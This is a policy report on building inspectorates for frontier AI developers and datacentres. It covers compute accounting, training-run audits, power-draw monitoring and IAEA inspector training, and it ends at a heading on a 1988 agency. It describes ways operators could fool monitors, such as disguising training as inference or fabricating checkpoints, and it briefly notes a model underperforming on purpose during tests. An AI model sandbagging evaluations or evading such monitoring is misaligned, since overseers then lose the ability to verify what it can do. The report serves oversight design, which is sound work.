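# How governments can train and keep people able to inspect AI developers and datacentres

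## What inspecting an AI developer or a datacentre involves

Governments check whether companies obey safety rules largely by sending inspectors. Nuclear plants, banks and chemical works have had trained inspectors with legal powers for decades. Advanced AI has almost no equivalent profession, although some rules that would need one are in force and others are under discussion. These rules include duties to report large training projects, tests before release, and limits on who may hold which chips.

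The rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of the day, and to datacentres, the buildings full of computers where such training happens. A datacentre may belong to the developer or to a cloud company that rents out its machines. The people who check developers and datacentres may be inspectors, auditors or evaluators. An inspector is a national or international official with legal authority to enter sites, examine records and question staff. An auditor works outside the state and checks a company against a standard, usually under contract. An evaluator, who may work in or outside government, tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves.

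### Training runs, chips and compute

A current AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. A training run adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the model fits its data. Using the finished model to answer questions is called inference. Training and inference both run on AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's datacentre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

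Regulators are interested in compute because an outsider can estimate it without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the compute used in a training run as a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model is, and they expect the proxy to get worse as better algorithms let smaller runs produce capable models. Laws still use it. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

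One multiplication gives the figure. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to enforcing American chip controls, set it out for audits of cloud companies:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds run

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100. Running them for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% of peak would take about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the European threshold. An inspector can count the chips, look up their speed and read the dates in a log, but the share of peak speed is harder to verify. If the company claimed 10%, the total would be 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. The inspection team therefore needs someone who knows what share is plausible for a given job, and most people who know this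 have run such jobs.

Checking compliance with a rule on advanced AI consists of auditing a training run, verifying what a datacentre's chips have been used for, and inspecting the building.

### Auditing a training run

The auditor checks whether the developer trained the model it claims to have trained, and whether that model meets the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates these questions because a developer can fail on either. It can make a false declaration, or it can honestly declare something forbidden and hope that nobody notices.

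An inspection begins with records. Scher and Thiergart describe a training transcript that the developer would keep during the run, containing the code and its settings, the data, the random seed, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The auditor reads the code to see what kind of model it trains and compares the logs with the declared chips and dates. If the rules restrict the training data, the auditor must examine that too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a limit on AI-generated text, which inspectors could enforce by running detection software over the training set, though it also says that defining which improvements in data are forbidden may be hard.

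Records can be forged, so the auditor next repeats part of the run. The auditor picks a stretch at random, loads the checkpoint from its beginning, runs the declared code on the declared data and compares the outcome with the checkpoint at its end. Because the stretch is short, this takes a small fraction of the original compute. Baker and colleagues point out that the results need only match approximately and that a developer might be able to fabricate checkpoints it never computed, so the auditor also needs tests for fabrication.

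The sample also has to run somewhere both sides can trust, because the developer will not let its weights leave and the auditor cannot trust the developer's machines. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" in which the auditor's side supplies and operates the chips while the developer controls everything that leaves the room. In 2025 they still listed building one as an open problem.

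The last step is testing the model itself. The auditor must first check that it is the right model, because developers often alter a model between outside testing and release, as Scher and Thiergart note. A chip can produce a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights and code it is running. If the chip is secure, matching hashes show that the tested and released models are the same, but today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a pilot of confidential evaluations with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In a cruder method, an inspector sits beside the developer's researchers and watches them run the tests. Neither method shows whether the tests bring out everything the model can do, particularly if the developer or the model is underperforming on purpose.

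The scarcest people for this job are machine-learning engineers who have worked on very large training runs. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three prominent models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the pool has surely grown since, but it is still small, and governments have to compete with the companies to recruit from it.

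Baker and colleagues rank experience in computer-security research as especially useful for developing these methods, since the checker has to assume that the other side may cheat. Security researchers would still need some retraining. Several of the security experts the RAND team interviewed said the situation differed from the ones they usually plan for, because the chip designer, the cloud company and the user might all be colluding against the checker. Lawyers to write the terms of access and protect trade secrets are easier to find.

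### Verifying what the chips have been doing

This job resembles bookkeeping, with chip-hours in place of money, and verification researchers call it compute accounting. The operator's whole argument is that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation. The 10,000 chips in the example yield 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can prove what 95% of those hours were used for, the remaining 1.08 million, at 40% of peak performance, amount to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for a hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

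As algorithms improve, inspectors can leave fewer chips unaccounted for, because an accounting error that was harmless one year may conceal something serious soon after. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, so a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Cloud companies already hold much of the information an inspector could use. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers act as record keepers and verifiers for the state. American policy then relied on President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They judged that billing data and basic technical measurements would probably let a provider tell a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute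 it used. Finding out what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, requires access to the customer's code and data. Many frontier developers also own their datacentres or have close ties to the owner, so the record keeper is hardly independent.

In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the provider collects allocation logs (which customer had which chips, and when), applies the multiplication above to each customer, and checks that the sum agrees with the hours it billed. An inspector then has to look for work missing from the books. Developers give an innocent reason for some mismatches: chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. Somebody has to tell that apart from a second, hidden job. Baker and colleagues list three physical signs of the latter:

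- declared work that runs slower than it should
- chips that draw more power than the declared work needs
- a detailed pattern of power use that does not fit the declaration

Devices that record traffic between the machines would give a further check.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted how far such measurements could be trusted. If training typically uses 40% of a chip's speed and inference 20% (illustrative figures, since real ones are mostly secret), a developer could disguise its training by slowing it to 20% and taking twice as long. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is more encouraging. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of GPU supply current with a sensor that loops around the cable, and fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and inference), so that anything unlike it would raise an alarm. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the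 time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. But when the recordings of permitted work left out idling, the monitor raised false alarms during 99.97% of idle time, and corrupt recordings can also undermine the method. A competent person therefore has to be present when the operator records the baseline. The study is also a preprint based on laboratory tests, in conditions far from those of a hall of thousands of chips run by a hostile operator.

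These methods concern chips that the inspector knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* treats small secret datacentres as the remaining gap in monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic as raw evidence of its compute use, does not cover undeclared machines. Finding undeclared machines relies on older, less technical methods, such as tracing chips from the factory onwards, studying satellite images, encouraging whistleblowers and following cash flows. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a company's claims fit its business. For example, a major AI company that said it spent a billion dollars of compute on weather simulations would invite questions.

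Inspecting a datacentre takes a wider mix of trades. Every tax authority already employs accountants and financial investigators, and electrical engineers who can install and read a power meter are not rare. But engineers who can read a cluster's scheduling logs and estimate how fast a declared job should run are scarce, because that estimate takes the same experience as auditing a training run.

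### Inspecting a facility

Avellar and Grunewald give the most practical account of a visit. The company first sends its export licence, a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the record and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They take photographs marked with the time and location, save screenshots of the inventory, and write a report listing every discrepancy.

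Inspectors can keep the labour manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the same assurance takes a sample of about 300. This calculation assumes that inspectors will notice when a chip is missing, and they may not. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should compare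 people's credentials with the list sent beforehand, test whether the equipment works and look for tampered labels. Getting a powered-on chip to identify itself with its built-in cryptographic key would provide stronger evidence but take longer.

Inspectors also need records to compare the count with. The general American record-keeping rules for exporters do not cover inventory logs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, mostly holds figures for cumulative shipments. Before any visit, lawyers therefore have to draft a requirement to keep the right records.

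An engineer can tell from a hall's cabling whether it is suited to large training runs, which link thousands of chips that constantly exchange large volumes of data. Inference needs only dozens or low hundreds of closely linked chips. Scher and Thiergart propose wiring chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Inspectors could trace the cables and examine the network equipment without reading any code, and cameras would show whether anyone changed the wiring or equipment later. Progress in distributed training, which spreads a run over poorly connected machines, may weaken this method. Electricity use is a coarser check, since a hall that draws far more than its declared chips can use contains other equipment. Baker and colleagues would also adopt a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks a plant's design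 during construction to rule out hidden rooms.

Inspectors can also interview staff. Interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they are unusually well suited to use at short notice. They work because large projects involve hundreds of people, who would find it hard to all tell the same false story convincingly. The questions have to stay within an agreed scope to protect secrets, and Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground, with guarantees for the interviewee's safety. Nobody knows how well interviews would work against a small, well-rehearsed group.

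People with most of the skills needed for inspections already exist. There are tens of thousands of datacentres, so technicians who know racks, cables and power feeds are fairly common, though AI companies want them too. Customs services and police forces train people to spot false labels and question witnesses. Interviewers who also know enough machine learning to notice an implausible answer are much rarer, so it may be more practical to pair an interviewer with a machine learning specialist.

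### Which checks work now

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated how feasible each method was and how many more years of development it would need. The table shows a selection of their estimates.

| Check | Feasibility | Development time | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry; counting chips and checking serial numbers | High | Under 1 year | Physical access; control of smuggling |
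| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | Protection for those who speak |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year | Limited progress in distributed training |
| Power and traffic patterns compared with a supervised baseline | High | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code, again after each major change |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Enough verified chip-hours |
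| Proof that the tested model is the deployed one | Medium | 1–4 years | Secure chips |
| Re-running samples of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years | A cluster that both sides trust |
| Secure monitoring processors beside or inside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | New hardware, made in large numbers |

Later surveys give much the same order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale of audit assurance by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, and Brundage and colleagues consider it not yet feasible, for organisational as well as technical reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements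 and finds that seven include on-site inspectors and four include verification mechanisms on the chips.

These verdicts assume an opponent that is hard to catch. Scher and Thiergart consider a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and Baker and colleagues want methods that work against states determined to conceal violations. A national regulator inspecting its own companies has an easier task, because companies are generally less able to deceive inspectors and more likely to obey the law, and their employees are more likely to report violations. A check that is too weak for a treaty between the United States and China may be good enough for domestic regulation.

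Where the technology is missing, giving inspectors more access can often make up for it. An inspector who may read all the code running on a cluster can classify the work without special hardware, and an inspector in the room can vouch for a test that no chip can yet certify. But this access exposes what the developer most wants to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with code access might have to live on site, with restricted communication home, until what they have seen is out of date, which could take months or a couple of years. Few engineers with other offers would accept that. Access also takes up skilled inspectors' time repeatedly, because a baseline of power readings is valid only until the developer introduces a new kind of work.

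### Training people before there are rules to enforce

Governments can agree on new rules within weeks of a shock, but they could not form a skilled inspectorate that quickly. The UN Security Council bound every member state to new rules on terrorist financing seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Baker and colleagues cite the response to those attacks as a sign that a severe AI incident might bring rival powers to an agreement relatively fast. Inspectors take longer to train because engineers learn to judge a training log by working on training runs, and an inspector must then also learn the law, how to handle secrets and how people behave when they are hiding something.

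Scher and Thiergart make a similar argument about equipment, listing measures that need to be started well before they are required. These include secure processors to fit beside existing chips (one to three years), new chips with stronger security (two to five years) and a datacentre that rival states would both trust. The list doesn't include staff, although their main fallback for missing equipment is to give inspectors more access, which is quick only if there are already inspectors to send.

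There is some force to the objection that a government cannot train people in methods nobody has settled. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research first, and Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the open problems they listed were receiving little or no work. A course written today on reading traffic recorders could be useless by the time anyone installs them. Inspectors without legal powers may also find little to inspect, and leave.

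But much of the work does not depend on how the research turns out. Inspectors will need to count chips and question staff under any rule. Scher and Thiergart expect reading code and re-running samples to stay useful even if developers change how they build models, whereas power readings and limits on links are tied to current practice. Baker and colleagues observe that much of the task is the same whatever the rule, because the checker must first establish which models, data and code the developer used.

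The unsettled methods also need people. Baker and colleagues propose starting with development and pilot programmes, then having first-rate security teams attack the results, and only then manufacturing equipment. Early recruits could staff the pilots, which would also give them work before a law passes.

Automation may cut the hours required. Avellar and Grunewald think that language models could do much of the document review, and Baker and colleagues consider AI agents as auditors, partly because their memory can be wiped after they have seen a company's secrets. Judging whether an agent had done the audit properly would still take the kind of engineer who is already hardest to hire.

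The reply to the objection is therefore stronger for some trades than others. There is little risk of waste in training facility inspectors and interviewers before the law is in place. For sensor and traffic analysis, it makes more sense to hire a few security researchers to help work out the method, and to hold large courses only once it is settled.

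## How the IAEA recruits and trains nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has trained nuclear engineers and scientists as inspectors for decades. It applies safeguards, which are measures to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Around 280 inspectors do the fieldwork, and a class of about a dozen recruits joins them in a typical year.

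A state declares what nuclear material it holds, and inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count the items and measure some of them. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) describes a day in the field. In the morning, a team of two to ten inspectors clears security, meets the plant's managers and reads its records. In the afternoon, they work inside the plant for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. They may examine seals for tampering, check cameras, or wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth to collect dust for the laboratory. At a spent fuel pond, one inspector identifies the fuel assemblies through a camera while a colleague compares them with the declared list. Counting chips and checking serial numbers in a datacentre would be similar work.

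### The vacancy notice

For its early 2025 training class, the IAEA published a single notice for several posts at grade P3, a middle grade for professional staff, in its three operations divisions and its Office for Verification in Iran. The notice was online by May 2024, at least nine months before training began in February or March 2025.

The agency required knowledge or experience of the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium mining to waste) and proven ability to observe accurately and write analytical reports in English. It treated earlier work in safeguards or other verification as an advantage. The IAEA Bulletin (2001) listed stricter requirements. Candidates needed a degree in a relevant science or engineering subject (accounting might also be accepted), some safeguards experience, and at least six years of relevant nuclear work for grade P3 or ten for P4. The agency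 seems to have since dropped the requirement for safeguards experience, and it may also have changed the number of years.

Nuclear specialists made up less than half of the inspectorate in 2001. About 26% of inspectors came from nuclear physics and related sciences and 20% from nuclear engineering. Another 29% came from other branches of engineering, 14% were chemists, and 7% had backgrounds such as accounting or economics. Three members of a later class had received most of their technical education at other employers' expense. One was a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, another had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and the third had spent 20 years as an engineer at Indonesia's nuclear energy agency.

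The IAEA advertised a tax-free base salary starting at $64,121 a year plus a cost-of-living supplement of $38,344, which comes to about $102,000 before deductions for pension and health insurance. It also offered a rent subsidy, a grant towards children's education, relocation expenses and six weeks of leave.

### The introductory course

Recruits begin with the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which has ten modules and lasts six months, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Eleven new inspectors completed it between July 2024 and June 2025, and another eleven started in March 2025.

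The course has to bring an accountant, a chemist and a reactor engineer to the same level. Recruits learn the fuel cycle, the agency's legal powers and how to audit a plant's nuclear accounts. They practise with seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits, and with instruments that measure material without altering it. The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes a class of 13 who took written and oral tests and did a final exercise at an operating power plant. In such an exercise, recruits audit the plant's records, verify its fresh and spent fuel, check seals and cameras, and document everything as they would in a real inspection.

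The IAEA's introductory course lasted ten weeks in 2001, about three months in 2010 and six months by 2025. Some of the increase may come from moving later courses into it. But inspectors also have more to learn, especially since the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that states can adopt to give the IAEA more information and wider access.

Much of the training for all safeguards staff happens at real nuclear sites. The IAEA ran 78 course sessions for them in the year to June 2025, including 34 outside Vienna, mainly at facilities in member states. The states provide the sites and many of the people who run the exercises. The IAEA has more than 60 active support projects with member states on training, and it calls access to the sites critical for inspectors to practise their skills. A state that stopped lending its plants would therefore weaken the training as well as the agency's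 finances.

### Supervised inspections and approval by states

After the introductory course, new inspectors go into the field with experienced colleagues. The 2001 curriculum then required further courses within a year or two on measurement techniques and more complicated plants. Enrichment plants and fuel factories are among the hardest to inspect because they hold material as gas, powder or liquid, which inspectors cannot simply count. Other courses covered environmental sampling, signs of undeclared activity, and how to observe a building and remember what was in it. A four-day workshop taught staff to combine all the information about one state into an evaluation. With more training and mentoring, inspectors can take charge of a site or become the officer responsible for a country.

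An inspector also needs the acceptance of each state they will visit. Under a standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA proposes a named official and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, and states must issue multiple-entry visas. States can later withdraw their acceptance. In June 2024 the IAEA's Board of Governors called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of approval for several experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2025). The agency can therefore hire and train an inspector whom the most important state on their list then refuses to admit.

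### Adding up the lead time

The lead time for a new inspector runs from when the IAEA advertises the post to when the recruit first works unsupervised. IAEA publications document most of this period.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to start of training | At least 9–10 months | Documented for the 2025 class |
| Introductory course | 6 months | Documented in 2025 |
| Accompanied inspections | 3–12 months | Estimate |
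| Further courses for complicated plants | Within 1–2 years of the introductory stage | Documented in 2001 |

A recruit therefore needs about 15 or 16 months from the notice to the end of the course. Accompanied inspections bring the total to roughly 18 to 28 months for routine work. For complicated plants, the total is 27 to 40 months if the 2001 pattern still holds.

The estimate for accompanied inspections assumes that recruits need between 13 and 52 days in the field, since the average inspector spends about 52 days there in a year. A talented recruit at a simple reactor might need fewer. State approval could add to the total, but the agency may be able to seek it during the course. The recruitment stage could also be longer than the table shows, because the notice may have opened before May 2024.

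These figures don't include the years before inspectors apply. Under the 2001 rules, a new P3 inspector needed a three- or four-year degree and six years of work experience, or about a decade of preparation. The agency's own course is short because recruits already have this preparation. Governments have set up inspectorates in months when they could borrow people with similar preparation.

### Where the candidates come from

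The IAEA and its members also try to enlarge the pool of future applicants. The main scheme for younger people is the Safeguards Traineeship, which has run since 1983 and gives preference to countries with little or no nuclear industry. The agency seems to adjust its length from time to time. The undated page *Safeguards training* gives ten months, the 2024 programme ran for nine, and the notice for the *2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme* gives approximately eight, starting on 1 February 2027.

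The 2027 programme has up to nine places. Applicants need a first degree in science or engineering and a nomination from their government, and the IAEA prefers candidates with two years of work experience or postgraduate study. Trainees receive about €3,000 in the first month and €2,050 a month after that. They study reactor physics, radiation protection and safeguards practice, mainly in Vienna, with some time at nuclear facilities.

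The traineeship does not guarantee a job, and graduates compete with all other applicants for vacancies. Many would also lack the six years of experience that the agency asked of P3 inspectors in 2001. By mid-2025 the programme had trained 191 people from 75 states, or between four and five a year. The IAEA's report does not give the number who became inspectors. Some trainees presumably return to their national nuclear authority, which is one of the programme's aims.

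Since 2024 the IAEA has tried to fill the gap between graduates and mid-career specialists with a programme called TechTrack, which seeks money from member states for up to 20 junior posts (grades P1 and P2). By mid-2025 people of more than 100 nationalities had applied, but the agency had not yet secured funding for all the posts.

Member states and universities offer shorter introductions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2026 International Nuclear Safeguards Intensive Summer Course* (2026) describes a one-week course in California for 36 professionals and graduate students. The center first offered the course in 2005 and runs it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In Europe, ESARDA (2026), an association for safeguards research, held the 24th edition of its own course this year. These courses are too short to train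 an inspector, but they introduce the career to students who might never have heard of it.

A full degree in safeguards came much later, in October 2021, when the Politecnico di Milano and the European Nuclear Education Network started a one-year master's course (World Nuclear News, *ENEN launches Master's course on nuclear safeguards*, 2021). Students take eight months of online modules, then spend six weeks in laboratories and three months on a project. The course accepts people without a nuclear background. Sama Bilbao y León, head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, said at the launch that traditional nuclear engineering degrees had given safeguards too little emphasis. The IAEA had nevertheless built a working inspectorate by teaching safeguards to graduates of those degrees itself.

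The IAEA trains far more national officials than inspectors. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency depends heavily on the officials who run this system. In the year to June 2025 the agency trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, about 30 for every new inspector who completed the introductory course. It also ran a mock inspection as part of a programme to strengthen the national authorities of selected countries.

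### Staff and workload since 1957

The IAEA's safeguards staff grew from 8 people in 1957 to 56 in 1969 and 282 in 1979, according to a training officer's slides, *The IAEA and its Safeguards System* (Zahradnik, 2011).

The staff grew sevenfold in the first twelve years and fivefold in the next ten. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, took effect in 1970. Even during the second, ten-year period, the department added a net average of only about 23 people a year, and not all of them were inspectors.

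Growth slowed afterwards. The IAEA had 213 designated inspectors at the end of 2000, 246 approved inspectors in its operations divisions at the end of 2008, and about 250 in 2010. The IAEA (2020) put the number at around 275, and about 280 worked in the field in 2021. These counts may not all cover the same groups of staff, because some technical staff outside the operations divisions are also approved as inspectors. In 2008, 108 of these staff were available for inspections in addition to the 246.

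Workload figures are also hard to compare over time. Older publications count inspections, whereas recent ones count "in-field verifications", which also include visits to check a plant's design and visits under the Additional Protocol. IAEA figures for 2023 use the wider category, as do the 2025 figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

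| Year | Inspectors | Facilities and other locations | Visits in the year | Visits per inspector | Source for visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 213 | About 900 | Nearly 2,500 inspections | 12 | IAEA Bulletin |
| 2008 | 246 | 1,131, of which 597 inspected | 2,036 inspections | 8 | Zahradnik |
| 2018 | About 275 | 1,314 | 3,011 verifications | 11 | IAEA |
| 2023 | About 280 (2021 count) | Over 1,300 | 3,136 verifications | 11 | IAEA |
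| 2025 | About 280 (2021 count) | Over 1,300 (2024 count) | Nearly 3,000 verifications | Just under 11 | Xinhua |

The number of facilities and locations per inspector rose slightly, from a little over four in 2000 to almost five in 2018. Each inspector travels more often than the table's visits per inspector suggest, because inspectors work in teams. The 2018 and 2023 figures both work out at about four and a half inspector-days per verification. Inspectors spent an average of about 50 days in the field in 2018, which leaves most of the working year for preparation, reports and analysis, though some travel for up to 100 days.

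The fall in inspections between 2000 and 2008 is probably related to a shift that Zahradnik describes towards a mix of measures that would reduce routine field inspections and increase the analysis of information in Vienna. Since then, equipment has done more of the monitoring. The agency had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, and at facilities in Canada and Japan software now helps inspectors review the images, or may soon do so. But the equipment also requires staff. In 2018 the department had 918 staff and contractors, including more than two non-inspectors for every inspector.

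### Length of service and money

The IAEA's Statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. The agency normally employs professional staff on fixed-term contracts for up to seven years in total, though it makes exceptions. Supporters of such a limit can argue that it spreads technical knowledge, since former inspectors take their skills home and new recruits bring recent experience of industry. A limit also frees posts for other nationalities, which matters to an agency whose inspectors came from 69 countries in 2001.

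The agency loses experience when inspectors leave after seven years. An inspector who needs the six-month course and then one or two years to qualify for complicated plants spends between a fifth and just over a third of that time becoming fully useful. Departing inspectors also take their knowledge of particular plants with them. Teams reduce this loss by including people who have visited the site before, and in 2024–25 the agency's internal quality audits focused on how it manages such knowledge.

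The published classes of new inspectors are too small for a strict seven-year limit. Replacing 280 inspectors every seven years would require 40 recruits a year, but the three classes with published numbers had 13, 11 and 11. The agency must make many exceptions to the limit, recruit larger classes in other years, or fill some posts by another route. Its 2025 report gives the number of new inspectors but not of departures, so the attrition rate can't be calculated from it.

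The budget also limits the number of inspectors. In 2018 the safeguards department had a regular budget of €138.6 million, plus €18.9 million in extra contributions. That is about €570,000 for each of its 275 inspectors, which covers laboratories, equipment, analysts and travel as well as salaries. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by almost a quarter from 2010 to 2018, and the IAEA complained that its budget had not kept pace.

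The regular budget pays for inspections, but the agency depends heavily on voluntary contributions to develop new capabilities, as it explains in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*. The TechTrack posts also need outside money, so donors can affect how many junior specialists the agency brings in, though they do not control the inspections.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The IAEA can train people to a fixed standard partly because the physics of nuclear material doesn't change. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which one cannot rule out making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect diversion within one month for unirradiated material that could go straight into a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and a year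 for material that needs further processing, such as low-enriched uranium. These targets help determine how often inspectors visit, and hence how many the agency needs.

A compute threshold resembles the IAEA's significant quantity but is much less stable, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given capability needs. There is no agreed AI equivalent of the one-month detection target, and a developer can copy a finished model far faster than a state can turn plutonium into a weapon.

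Nuclear inspectors can also use physical traces, since the IAEA's laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on a cotton swipe. A chip keeps no comparable trace of a finished calculation, so datacentre inspectors who arrive later depend on logs and any sensors that were running at the time.

Nuclear inspectors do more than measure, though. They are also trained to look for undeclared activity, which is closer to looking for a hidden training run. Before 1991, inspectors checked the two reactors and fuel laboratory that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha site. Zahradnik's maps show that other buildings there housed secret work on enrichment, uranium metal and weapon design. The agency responded by adding the courses on undeclared activity and on observation to its curriculum. Zahradnik also warns that no safeguards system can give absolute assurance that a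 state has no secret programme.

The IAEA also benefits because its tools change slowly. It had used the same type of metal seal since the 1960s, and in 2025 inspectors were still switching to the replacement. An inspector trained in 2001 could return today and recognise many of the tools. Even so, the IAEA spent much of the 1990s working out the lessons of Iraq and teaching them to its existing workforce. An AI inspectorate could not take that long to revise its course. It might have to rewrite the technical modules for every class and send serving inspectors back to take them.

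The agency's old requirement of six years' experience would also exclude almost everybody in AI. Nobody in 2026 could have six years' experience with training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was one of the first models that outside estimates placed above that level.

The IAEA can attract experienced nuclear engineers with a tax-free income of about $100,000 and generous allowances, and the people in the 2010 class described the job as a privilege and a way to work for peace. The same pay would attract far fewer engineers from frontier AI developers, which pay much more. The IAEA still has to work to find recruits, as TechTrack shows, and renewed interest in nuclear power may create more competition for its candidates. But it hasn't had to staff an inspectorate during a boom like the one in AI.

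### Which features of the pipeline transfer

An AI inspectorate could follow the IAEA's model by hiring people who gained their technical experience in companies, universities and other public bodies, then spending about six months teaching them law, evidence and inspection. That would work for network engineers, security researchers, accountants and datacentre technicians, because there are already a fair number of them. Engineers who have worked on very large training runs are scarcer, so the inspectorate would have to accept candidates with less experience or assign the few it can hire to the cases that need them. The IAEA's example supports this approach, since its inspectors have a mix of backgrounds and it has never required all of them to be nuclear physicists.

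Practice at working sites matters at least as much as classroom teaching. A government could arrange it at a public supercomputing centre, where instructors could stage a declared AI training run, add an undeclared job and ask recruits to find it. Commercial datacentres would be more realistic, but their operators have to protect customers' secrets and have no obvious reason to volunteer. A law on AI inspection could require operators to host exercises, with limits on what trainees may see. Without such a requirement, the inspectorate would depend on operators' goodwill, as the IAEA depends on that of its member states.

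An AI inspectorate could use accompanied inspections almost unchanged once it has experienced staff. The IAEA can pair a recruit with a colleague who knows the plant, but the first AI inspectors would have to learn from outside specialists, or from inspectors in other fields who know how to question staff and handle evidence. This is a reason to keep the first class small and recruit larger ones once its members can supervise. An inspectorate that doubled in size each year would have one newcomer for every experienced inspector.

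The limit on length of service might do less harm in AI inspection than in nuclear inspection. Practical knowledge of training runs goes out of date, so an inspector who returns to industry after a few years and later comes back may be more useful than one who stayed. But an inspectorate most needs to keep its knowledge of which records each company holds, what its datacentres normally look like, and where its earlier declarations turned out to be wrong. Permanent staff could hold that knowledge while the machine-learning specialists come and go.

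State approval of individual inspectors is a feature of international agreements. A national regulator would have no reason to let an AI company refuse an inspector, except perhaps over a conflict of interest, such as shares in a competitor. In a treaty between the United States and China, each side would probably demand a veto, and the Iranian case shows that a veto can exclude the most experienced inspectors. An international AI inspectorate would therefore need spare inspectors of several nationalities for each specialised task.

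Training the staff of inspected organisations may be the easiest part to start early. The IAEA teaches national officials to keep accounts that its inspectors can use, and AI developers and cloud companies will need staff who can keep similar accounts of chips, training logs and checkpoints. This training doesn't require the power to enter sites, so a government can begin as soon as it has decided which records it wants.

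## Three inspectorates built at short notice

The IAEA takes roughly 18 to 28 months to turn an applicant into an inspector for routine work. Governments have sometimes needed a whole inspectorate sooner than that. The United States built one in 1988 to carry out a missile treaty, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention staffed another in 1997, and the United Nations sent a third into Iraq in 2002, nineteen days after the Security Council ordered new inspections. All three had prepared more than these dates suggest, and they saved time mainly by hiring or borrowing people who already knew the weapons.

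### The On-Site Inspection Agency, 1988

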